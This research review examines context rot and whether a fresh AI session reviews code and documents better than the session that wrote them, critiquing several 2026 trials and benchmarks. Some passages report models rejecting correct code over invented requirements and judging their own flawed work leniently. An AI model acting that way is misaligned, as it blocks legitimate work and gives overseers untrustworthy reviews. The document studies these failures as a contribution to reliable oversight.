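Long sessions can also make a model less accurate without making it biased, a problem often called context rot. The newest models have greatly reduced it on simple retrieval. In a test that hides eight similar items in a long text, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for texts of up to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

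Tasks that require more than retrieval remain harder. GraphWalks asks a model to trace connections through a network described in its context. According to Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on one version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. It still scored 97.5 at a million on an easier version, so length alone did not cause the drop. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) similarly found that several leading models did well on its easier tasks at 128,000 tokens, but all of them did much worse as the tasks became harder.

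A model's accuracy also depends on what else is in the context. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on finding a fact in a longer text. Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy for four of them, but a single statement giving a different value for the same fact made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times as large. Working sessions contain many such conflicts, because a model that reads a file, changes it and reads it again has both versions in context. The position of evidence can matter as well. The three models in *General Decision Models* (2026), including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context.

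A reviewer that forgets a failed test from hours ago could just as easily forget one that passed. Forgetting therefore weakens its ability to tell good code from faulty code without necessarily pushing its ratings in one direction, as bias does. The two can look identical in a single review, since either can lead the model to approve faulty code. One way to check is to ask the model what the test showed. If it reports the failure correctly and still approves the code, forgetting is not the reason. A short reminder of the important facts helps a forgetful reviewer but not necessarily a biased one.

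Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models that searched for answers to difficult questions. As their searches grew longer, the models more often gave up or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before they ran out of context. This happened even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts. Among searches of similar length, those with more failed steps generally ended this way more often. A record of failure may therefore make a model too pessimistic, although a difficult search would also produce more failed steps.

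Telling the models to keep searching hardly helped, but replacing the history with summaries raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0% on one set of questions. The model also made more than twice as many tool calls in those runs, so part of the gain came from extra work.

A longer history can also help a model. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with context limits of 200,000 and one million tokens. Under both limits, the model could save files and notes outside the context. With the larger limit, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

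### Drift or learning

As with session bias, a changed view counts as drift only if the evidence does not justify it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies a similar test to the opinions of people who talk to a chatbot, and its annotators worked from a log of the new facts that came up in each session. A comparison of a model's views before and after a session does not include such a log.

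Geng and colleagues tried to find out how much of the change came from information. They blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question and had the models read the rest. For Grok 4 and a set of conservative texts, the rate of change stayed at 90% after they removed 200 such sentences. They conclude that the general framing of the texts mattered more than specific facts, which would suggest drift. But reading only the 50 most relevant sentences also produced a rate of 90%, so specific content was enough by itself. The test also covered only ten questions and six texts, and the researchers selected sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss a relevant argument about a different subject.

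A model can both drift and learn from the same session history. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, the real history altered a model's tone and also helped it fill in the details of its next tool call, such as file names. Ding and colleagues attribute this benefit to knowledge of the task because it nearly vanished when the next step belonged to a different task.

Even GPT-5's 54.7% may include some learning. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the potentially harmful requests in the debates, and Geng and colleagues note that this made Claude more likely to convince its opponent that a request was harmful. If GPT-5 first agreed to such a request and then declined it, it may have responded to a good argument. The 54.7% doesn't separate such changes from those in which GPT-5 gave in to a bad argument.

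## Does review in a fresh session catch more errors?

A model rates its work more leniently when the work appears in its own turn, and a long history can also shift its judgement. A reviewer in a fresh session avoids these effects but has less information, so it may not catch more errors. The direct test is to give one model the same flawed artifacts in both kinds of session and count the errors it reports. In March 2026, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) described such a trial and reported a clear lead for fresh sessions. Song has since published a correction that removes most of that lead.

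### Thirty artifacts and four kinds of review

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts, all in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all: one false fact, one contradiction, one feature that would cause trouble in real use, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission. For example, it changed a function that counts business days to treat Saturday as a working day. In a talk about MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, it credited the standard to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

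Opus 4.6 reviewed each artifact three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. In one condition, which Song calls cross-context review, a fresh instance saw only the artifact. In another, a fresh instance also saw the request that had produced it. In a third, the model reviewed the artifact in the same session that had produced it, with the whole conversation in view. In the fourth, the model reviewed the artifact a second time in that session, with its first review in view. All the prompts asked about facts, consistency, practical use, possible misreadings and completeness.

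The table gives the F1 scores for each run, as Song later recalculated them.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | Artifact and generation conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4%, excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Artifact and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
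| Same session, second review | Artifact, conversation and first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

### A lead that came from one run

In the first version of the paper, Song reported an average of 24.6% for the same-session reviewer and claimed a significant lead for the fresh reviewer over all three alternatives. For each comparison, the calculated probability of a difference that large arising by chance was below 1%. But these tests used only the first run, which was by far the fresh reviewer's best. Song also wrote that the ranking was the same in all three runs, but the table contradicts this. The same-session reviewer came first in the second run. In the third, both the fresh reviewer with the request and the second same-session review scored higher than the fresh reviewer with the artifact alone.

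Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, audited the records of the reviews, which had run inside Claude Code. The main session had copied the findings into files without keeping the reviewers' original output. For the third run of same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, and dropped the run. Dropping it raised the same-session average to 27.1% and cut the fresh reviewer's lead from 4.0 points to 1.5. Song treats the other records as unverified.

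The audit also included a better statistical test, which averages all available runs for each artifact and corrects for the number of comparisons. The test is strict because it covers nine comparisons, six of them with reviewers from other companies. Only fresh-session review's lead over a second same-session review passed. Including the doubtful run doesn't change the result, so the original claim, which depended on one good run, would have failed even with clean records.

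Across the two runs still available for both conditions, the fresh reviewer scored about four points higher than the first same-session review, but it was 11.5 points higher in one run and 3.6 lower in the other. The fresh reviewer's results varied just as widely between runs. With the same specified prompt and the same artifacts, it matched 56 of the 150 planted errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third. A developer who tries both methods once on a few files could easily conclude that either one is better.

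The one lead that held up also has a weakness. For the second same-session review, the model was told that it might have missed something and asked to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. Song appears to have scored the second list of findings alone, since another calculation in the audit adds the two lists together. A reviewer that followed the instructions would then lose credit for errors it had already reported. This can't fully explain the lead, because in the first run the two same-session lists together matched only 53 planted errors, fewer than the single fresh review, although that was again the fresh reviewer's best run.

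### The missing request and the English reviews

The artifact-only reviewer lacked both the conversation and the original request, so the 1.5-point gap between it and the same-session reviewer could come from either. The fresh reviewer that saw the request is a closer comparison, and it scored 3.3 points below the same-session reviewer. Song reports no test of this difference in the corrected data, and the subagent role may also have affected the result.

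In the first version, Song argued that the request itself biases a reviewer, because any material from the artifact's production anchors its judgement. A simpler possibility is that a reviewer with the request spends its effort checking whether the artifact does what the user asked, while many of the planted errors would be errors whatever the user asked. Results from other models do little to show which explanation is right. In the later paper, withholding the request changed the F1 scores of three reviewers from Google and OpenAI by −0.2 to +3.0 points, and Song did not test whether these changes were more than chance.

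The reviews also differed in language. According to the first version, both kinds of fresh reviewer answered in English and both kinds of same-session reviewer in Korean. In the audit, Song found that 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in the first run were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The answer key was in Korean, so a scoring method that compares words may have missed correct findings in English and understated the fresh reviewer's lead. Song also suggested that the model may reason better in English, which would have increased that lead, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

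### How the scoring worked

A program counted a finding as a match for a planted error if it scored at least two points. Naming the same line earned three points, and naming a line within five lines of the error earned one. Shared keywords earned up to four points, and the right error type earned one more. A reviewer that objected to a variable name on line 12 would therefore get credit for an off-by-one error planted on that line. A reviewer that described the error correctly, but in different words and without a line number, might get no credit. Song did not check the matches by hand.

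A later experiment shows how much the scores depend on these rules. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) reran the artifact-only condition with Korean prompts and a matcher that could handle Korean word endings. F1 rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, and recall almost doubled, from 27.1% to 52.9%. Song attributes the rise to the matcher rather than to better reviews, because rescoring the original reviews gave similar values. The nine-point rise in F1 is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four conditions. Song didn't rerun same-session review, so it is unknown whether its scores would have risen as much.

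The program also counted every finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm. The fresh reviewer made about 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 3.1 counted as false alarms. Some of these may have been real defects that Opus 4.6 introduced when it wrote the artifact. Finding such a defect lowered a reviewer's measured precision, even though fresh review is supposed to be most useful for catching these errors.

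Song also measured how much pairs of reviews overlapped in the errors they found, which depends less on the average scores. For each pair, Song divided the number of planted errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. The overlap averaged 52.2% for two artifact-only reviews and 59.9% for an artifact-only review and a same-session review. If the session history had made the model miss particular errors, the mixed pairs should have overlapped less. The overlap also depends on how many errors each review finds, so this isn't a strict test, but it gives no sign that the two kinds of review tend to miss different errors.

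### Planted errors in a reconstructed session

A planted error is a poor substitute for a model's own mistake. If a model chose a bad design, its session history may contain reasons for that choice, and the model may defend it later. The history contains no reasons for a planted error, such as making Saturday a working day, because the model never chose it. Khullar and colleagues also found that self-attribution bias is strongest for work the model has just generated. Song's trial may therefore understate how lenient a model is when it reviews its own mistakes in the same session.

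Recall measured on planted errors probably also overstates the share of a model's own errors that either reviewer, fresh or not, would find. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images in a fresh context, without being told who wrote them. They were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

The "same session" was a reconstruction too. The tool that ran the reviews starts a separate session each time, so the history must have been added, and nobody recorded the prompts these sessions received. It is unclear whether the history contained the original artifact or the flawed copy. If it contained the original, the reviewer could compare the two versions and see what had changed, which a real same-session reviewer could not do. If it contained the flawed copy, the model's own turn included errors the model had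 not made.

In Song's specification, the review request follows the generation conversation and includes the artifact again, so the work appears in a user message, where models judge it less leniently. Chen and colleagues attribute their own results to what they call addressability. In their account, a model can often check a claim inside its own reasoning but has not learned to treat it as a separate object, and repeating the claim under an external role makes it one. If Song's sessions followed the specification, the review request made the whole artifact a separate object in this way, which may have removed much of the bias the trial was meant to measure.

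The conversation history was probably short as well. Song made the artifacts from fixed prompts, so each conversation may have contained little more than one request and one reply. Bias and task knowledge had little chance to build up as they could in a programmer's session, which can contain hours of decisions, corrections and failed attempts.

### A trial with design documents

An independent trial in November 2026, Farrag's *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, used longer histories and a better scoring method. It built on a workflow from *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026), an essay on Google's research site. In that workflow, a person develops a software design in conversation with an "elephant", a session with a long memory of the project. A "goldfish", a fresh session without that conversation, then reads the design document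 and explains what it means. The trial tested what the goldfish gains or loses by not knowing the conversation.

Farrag took 47 public design documents and had a model plant nine defects in each. Another session wrote a conversation of about 2,000 words between a developer and the model to go with each document. Three of the defects were visible in the document itself, such as a claim that a program emits ten events next to a list of twelve. In another three, the document left out a decision that the developer and the model had agreed on, and in the last three it contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation.

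Two fresh instances of the same Claude Opus model, given the same instructions, then read each document three times as reviewers. One received only the document. The other also received the conversation and was told that this was its own earlier exchange.

| Type of defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Omitted decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
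| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The figures for visible defects are the most relevant to bias, because both reviewers had everything they needed to find them. If reading the conversation had made a reviewer more lenient, its recall should have fallen, but it hardly did. Farrag had decided in advance to call the reviewers equivalent if they differed by less than 15 points. After correction for scoring errors, the document-only reviewer led by 0.6 points, with a plausible range from 2.9 points behind to 4.5 ahead. This is stronger evidence than Song's failure to detect a difference, because it all but rules out a large one under the conditions tested.

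Reviewers who saw the conversation scored about 32 points higher on omitted decisions. The gap on conflicts was almost inevitable, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. With longer conversations of around 10,000 words, tested on 15 of the documents, reviewers still caught about 90% of visible defects.

Three models from different developers judged whether each review had reported each defect. Farrag tested these judges with findings written to match a defect and with invented defects that no document contained. The judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 matching findings and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 invented defects. The main results also held under an earlier version of the judging rules. However, they measure only recall, so they do not show whether one reviewer raised more false alarms than another about sound parts of the design.

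The main limitation of Farrag's trial is that neither reviewer had written the design. The conversation came from another session, and only a written statement linked it to the reviewer. Such statements have little effect on a model's ratings. The trial is therefore a good test of whether background material makes a reviewer overlook visible faults, but a weak test of whether a model defends its own work. Farrag proposes a comparison with a session that wrote the design.

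Farrag also ran a small test on real defects, checking whether reviews of earlier versions of 11 documents reported a fault that the developers later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation found three and the reviewer without one found four, too small a difference to show which is better. Both did far worse than the 87–88% they reached on planted visible defects. This suggests that planted defects are easier to find than the ones developers actually make, but the evidence is weak, with only one review per document.

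### Separate evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have reported gains from using separate models to produce and check work, but they did not run controlled comparisons of review in fresh and existing sessions. At Anthropic, Prithvi Rajasekaran built a system with a planner, a generator and a separate evaluator, and compared it with a single agent on one task, building a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the larger system's game was playable. The larger system cost over 20 times as much.

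The evaluator alone doesn't explain this result. The planner had expanded a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, and the generator and evaluator agreed on detailed tests before each stage of the work. The evaluator also clicked through the running program like a user, which finds faults that reading the code may miss. The generator had to assess its own work at the end of each stage, and the evaluator still found bugs afterwards, which resembles a comparison between sessions. But a second check with a browser would probably find more bugs whichever session ran it.

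Rajasekaran's later experience suggests that the benefit depends on how hard the task is for the model. After the switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the generator could do more tasks reliably on its own, and for those the evaluator became unnecessary overhead. The evaluator still helped with parts of the work at the edge of the model's abilities.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports results for a commercial version of fresh-session review. A grader checks the output against the user's criteria in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning does not influence it, and the agent then tries again. Task success rose by up to 10 points over "a standard prompting loop", with gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The baseline was not same-session review, so written criteria and repeated attempts could account for much of the gain. An earlier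 Anthropic announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, attributed what looks like the same 10-point figure to the product as a whole.

A separate verifier might help even if session bias did not exist. *VeriHarness* (2026), which presents a system for checking long tasks, gives four reasons. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree. It can focus entirely on testing particular claims. It can look up a source or repeat a calculation that nobody thought to check before, and it can use checklists drawn from past failures. A user could arrange most of this inside the production session. When a company reports that a separate evaluator improved its product, the improvement may come from any of these methods rather than from the fresh session.

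### Why the results differ

Khullar and colleagues found a clear advantage for a new context, while Song and Farrag found little or no advantage on faults visible in the artifact. Where the work appeared in the conversation may explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues compared work in the model's own turn with work in a user message. In the trials by Song and Farrag, as far as their designs show, both reviewers received the work as material for review, and the trials varied the background that came with it. The errors also differed, with Khullar and colleagues testing models on patches the models had written and Song and Farrag using planted errors.

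If this explanation is right, pasting the work back into the old session as a new message may bring much of the same benefit. The trials do not show that removing the rest of the conversation helps a reviewer find more errors, and Farrag's result makes a large benefit unlikely for visible faults in a design document. Developers most often hear the advice to start a new session when a production session has run for hours and contains the model's own mistakes. None of these trials used such a session, so whether removing the conversation helps there remains an open question.

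### How much a fresh reviewer misses

Whatever its advantage over the production session, a fresh reviewer can still be a weak check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models each reviewed 2,180 implementations of software requests, half of them wrong. Every wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. Most of the work came from models other than the reviewer, so self-attribution can explain little of the result. A measure called Youden's J summarises how well a reviewer separates the two:

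J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that always accepts or always rejects scores 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The two groups had very different thresholds for accepting an implementation, but were similarly poor at distinguishing correct ones from wrong ones, at least with the information they had in the test.

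Code review agents with access to the files do better but still miss many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarked such agents. The agent opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but it identified the bug in only 56.2%. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of turns.

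A fresh session also leaves the reviewer with some of what the author said about the work. In a task from Selenium, a tool that automates web browsers, every model in the benchmark approved a faulty condition. The author had explained what the condition was supposed to do in a code comment and in the description of the change, and the models accepted this without checking whether the condition worked as described.

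## What does a reviewer miss when it lacks the background?

A sceptic could say that a fresh reviewer is no less biased than the session that did the work and simply knows less. Farrag's results fit this view, since the reviewer without the conversation did no better on visible defects and far worse on the rest. If this held everywhere, a new session would lose task knowledge and gain nothing. Any extra objections it raised would then come from not knowing the answers to them rather than from greater independence.

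### False alarms and missed faults

The same reviewer can also approve a function that is wrong. Suppose the user told the production session that a missing customer record must stop the sale, because the shop has to issue a receipt for every purchase. The function does contain a null check, but it silently does nothing when there is no record. Nothing in the code shows that this breaks the requirement, so it looks like careful programming to the reviewer. This mistake is harder to catch than a false alarm, which at least gives someone a report to check.

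Both errors occur in real software. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI agents and older tools on large programs. One older tool, CodeQL, which searches code for risky patterns without using a language model, issued 6,345 warnings about null values in the multimedia project GPAC. Of these, 4,827 came from a single convention. The functions never return null when programmers use them as the project intends, so the code that calls them doesn't check for it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of enterprise software, reports that people need about ten minutes to check a warning, or three if a model explains it. At ten minutes each, the 4,827 warnings would take about 800 hours to check, while someone who knew the convention could dismiss them all at once.

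AI agents make similar mistakes. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing memory it had reserved. The caller released the memory in that case, so there was no leak.

The study also shows how reviewers miss real faults when they lack background knowledge. Many projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise them can't tell when memory hasn't been released. Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex both missed a leak of this kind in a file of more than 17,000 lines. When the researchers gave the agents a list of each project's memory functions, Claude Code's recall on 50 known leaks rose from 80% to 96%, and Codex's from 68% to 90%. The agents and the code stayed the same, so this is good evidence that missing background causes missed faults. However, a real reviewer can't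 count on having a complete list, as the agents did, and the comparison covers recall but not false alarms.

### False alarms that background would not prevent

The same study sorted 5,896 false alarms from all its tools by cause. Only 14.6% came from an incomplete view of how data moves between functions and files, while 63.3% came from mistaking harmless code for risky code. The 14.6% figure is probably too low, because the researchers gave each false alarm a single cause and checked first whether the tool had mistaken harmless code for risky code. Some of those mistakes also came from not knowing how a project's functions behave.

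Models also reject correct code even when they are given the requirement. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined their reasons and found that some models invented requirements or objected over extreme cases that nobody had asked the code to handle. Others predicted crashes from missing values without any evidence in the code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had found the same tendency in earlier models. A fresh instance might therefore object to the missing null check even when it can see the caller. That objection would come from inherited bias, which the session's history would not necessarily correct.

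A model may also fail to apply a requirement that it has been given. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases where models approved wrong code. In 32% of them, the model lacked the information that the task called for particular elements from the surrounding code. In another 37%, it overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required.

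### How often the changed lines are enough

Developers usually review a pull request, a set of proposed changes, by reading the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had software engineers judge how much a reviewer would need to see to raise each of 1,505 confirmed issues in 200 pull requests. The changed lines were enough for 754 issues, or half. Another 518 required the whole file, and 233 required other files or the pull request's description.

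Five models then reviewed the changes with only the title and description as background. The table shows their recall.

| Model | Changed lines are enough | Whole file needed | Wider repository needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 41% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 25% | 21% |

Every model found fewer of the issues that required more background, but still found a surprising number of them. The description may have supplied the missing background. A model can also guess, for instance by commenting that other callers may need the same change. The models' recall may also look better than it should, because engineers built most of the answer key by checking comments written by models, including all five of these.

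Adding three passages of related code, found by a search for shared words, barely changed the models' F1 scores. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra code cut Claude's F1 by 31%, but their main results appear to attach these scores to the wrong models. The recall figures for the three groups of issues add up to the published totals only if the scores are reassigned. After that correction, Claude's F1 is 14.6% with the extra code and 14.5% without it, and no model's F1 changes by more than 0.7 points.

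These issues also concern background that exists somewhere in the project, unlike a wish that the user expressed only in conversation.

### A benchmark in which more context made reviews worse

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) reported that models reviewed code less well as they received more context, which would favor reviewers without the background. Kumar collected 350 pull requests with comments from human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them. Each model reviewed three versions of each pull request. The first contained the diff and a short summary, the second added code from the changed files, and the third also included outlines of the tests. GPT-5.2 judged whether the models' comments matched the human ones.

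The overall score in the table gives the most weight to recall, then precision, and less to qualities such as usefulness. It subtracts points for invented claims and repetition.

| Model | Human-flagged issues found, diff only | Score, diff only | Score, with file code | Score, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
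| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

With the diff alone, the models found 21–31% of the issues that people had flagged, although Kumar's summary gives the range as 15–31%. All eight scored lower with full context than with the diff alone, but the two Mistral models scored slightly higher with full context than with the middle version. Kumar gives recall only for the diff-only version, so it is unclear whether the models found fewer issues with more context or made more false claims.

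The three versions contained only about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens, a few pages of text, so length can't explain the drop, as Kumar points out. Kumar concludes that models have trouble keeping their attention on the changed lines when other code appears beside them. But the way the inputs were built suggests simpler explanations.

The added material probably took space from the diff. Even the diff-only version showed changes from at most four files, while half the pull requests in the collection changed six or more. The models therefore could not have found some of the faults that people had flagged. In that version, the summary and basic details took up about 400 tokens, leaving up to 1,600 for the diff. The middle version added 400 to 800 tokens of code from the changed files, but its total grew by only 200. For inputs with test outlines, Kumar aimed to give the diff 40% of the space,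 or about 1,000 tokens of 2,500. A reviewer who sees less of a change will find fewer faults in it, however useful the other material is. Kumar has published the inputs, so anyone could check this by counting how much of each diff they contain.

The added code was also out of date. Kumar's software always took it from the files as they were before the change, so the models saw old code next to a diff that replaced parts of it. This may have caused the kind of conflict that lowered accuracy in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*.

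The answer key is another weakness, because a model that used the extra context to find a real fault got no credit for recall if no human reviewer had mentioned it. Such faults may be common, since only 391 of the 1,505 confirmed issues in the collection by Zhang and colleagues came from the original human reviews.

Kumar's most striking result concerns pull requests whose issues depend on surrounding code in the same file. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received that code, while its score on issues visible in the changed lines stayed about the same. But the paper gives two incompatible breakdowns of the 350 pull requests:

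| Where the issue is visible | Share in the description of the method | Share in the dataset statistics |
|---|---|---|
| In the changed lines | 34% | 66% |
| In the same file | 40% | 21% |
| In other files | 26% | 12% |

The dataset statistics are probably right, since they agree with a separate count by programming language. Whether or not they are, the classification depends on whether a human comment was attached to a changed line, and such a comment may still require knowledge of another file. The drop for Sonnet was therefore measured on 40 pull requests that may not belong in the same category. SWE-PRBench is reasonable evidence against filling a tight limit with extra material, but weak evidence that a reviewer is better off without background.

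### Context chosen for the change

Carefully chosen context does help. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 changes to programs written in Go. A second model revised the code according to each comment. The researchers counted a success if at least one revision exactly matched the human developers' revision. This is a strict test, and even the human reviewers' comments led to a match in only 36.1% of cases.

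| Context added to the diff | Average lines added | Comments per change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random code from files changed at the same time | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| The function that contains the change | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the change | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from files changed at the same time | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0% |
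| Containing function and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
| All three chosen kinds | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

The best combination beat the diff alone by 3.8 points. Some of this gain may come from longer lists of comments, which have more chances to contain a match. Random code also helped a little. Comparing chosen code with random code is fairer because the amount of text was the same and the lists were almost equally long, and chosen code still led by about 2.5 points. The test covers one language and an older model, and it doesn't count false alarms.

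More context did not always help. With the researchers' detailed instructions, all three kinds of context together did worse than the best pair. With a shorter prompt, all three together did best, but reached only 24.7%.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, found that excess context lowered scores more. They tested seven models on 601 reviews of Python code, and every model scored higher with only the file that a text search ranked most relevant than with five files. The difference ranged from 0.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.7 for Qwen3-235B. Six of the seven also did better with that one file than with all the files that the pull request changed. Every version included a description of the problem and some additional code, so the experiment can't show whether one file is better than none.

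An example from the Go study helps explain these results. One change added a function that deleted test data using an outdated version of an interface, "v1alpha1". A human reviewer asked whether it should be "v1beta1". When DeepSeek-V3 saw only the diff, it made a generic suggestion to check that the data existed before deleting it. When it also saw the matching function for creating the data, which used the newer version, it pointed out the discrepancy.

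In another change, code for encrypted connections passed the label "http" where it should have passed "tls". The model caught the error when it could compare the line with similar code in which "http" was correct. After the researchers added definitions and uses of the names involved, the model no longer reported the error, although the similar code was still in its context.

Context helps a review when it supplies a fact needed to judge the change, such as which version the rest of the project uses or whether a caller has already checked a value. It distracts the model when it introduces other things to comment on or conflicts with the code under review. For the missing null check, the few lines of the caller that look up the customer are more useful than five whole files that contain the function's name. The original request may add little if the faults don't depend on it, as in Song's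 trial.

### Reviewers that can look things up

A reviewer with access to the repository can search for the answers to such questions itself. Claude Code and Codex both had this access in the vulnerability study. On 24 current projects, Codex made 32 tool calls per warning, and Claude Code made 21. Of Codex's 44 warnings, 9 were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Codex's more thorough checking. But the two agents ran on different models, and Codex also judged which warnings were false, including its own warnings. People checked 621 of these judgments and agreed with 94%.

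Access to the repository can also make a reviewer report less. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 8.7% and a recall of 42.9% when it saw only the diff and description. Inside Claude Code, where it could explore the repository, its precision rose to 39.9% but its recall fell to 10.1%. Precision rose and recall fell for the other four models too. Exploring the repository may have ruled out many false alarms, but the agents also reported far fewer problems overall, so part of the change may come from a higher threshold for reporting.

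### New auditors and old ones

Financial auditing has a similar tradeoff between independence and knowledge. An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors and others who rely on them. After many years with one client, an auditor may become too trusting or too keen to keep the contract, but a new one has to learn how the business works. European Union rules require listed companies, banks and insurers to change auditors after ten years, or up to 24 in some cases, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

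Much of the evidence comes from Italy, which introduced compulsory rotation decades earlier. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* found that new auditors there charged 16% less than normal for their first year's work but spent 17% more hours on it. The audited earnings figures were still of lower quality in the first three years than later, so the extra hours did not make up for what the new auditors didn't know. An older Italian study, reported in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, found that the stock market regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company than in any other.

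Other findings support a fresh look. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the "key audit matters" that European auditors highlight in their reports, and found evidence in favour of changing firms. Independence also seems to matter in Italy, where an audit firm could serve up to three terms of three years. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* describes research by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta that found the best audits in the third term. The firm could not be reappointed after that, so it had less reason to please the client. But it also had six years of experience with the company by then, so the better audits may be due to independence, experience or both.

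Switching to a fresh AI instance looks like a worse trade than switching auditors. The fresh instance has the same weights as the session it replaces, so the switch adds less independence than hiring another audit firm does. It also doesn't get to know the client over several years, as a new auditor does.

Any part of the first-year weakness that comes from incentives, however, may not carry over to AI reviewers. According to Sumy National Agrarian University's summary of research on Italian audit partners, the individuals who lead an audit, partners who will soon have to leave a client have less reason to learn its business. A language model has no contract to renew and no later years in which learning about the client would be useful.

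## Do fresh instances of one model make the same mistakes?

A good brief can supply much of the task knowledge that a fresh reviewer lacks, but it doesn't change the reviewer's weights. Suppose a model has learned incorrectly that a library function returns sorted results, and one session writes a program that relies on this. A fresh instance that reviews the program is likely to make the same mistake, and five fresh instances may all approve the same fault. Adding reviewers of the same model helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

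### Shared error and chance error

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two fresh instances can answer the same question differently. Some of a model's error changes from session to session, and some recurs every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of error with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank.

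Answers to such questions can be wrong by a factor of thousands, so the researchers counted errors in powers of ten. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They divided the error of each answer into three parts:

Error of one answer = overall bias + shared error on the question + residual

The overall bias is the model's average error over all questions. The shared error is the model's average error on one question minus the overall bias. The residual is one instance's answer minus the model's average answer to that question.

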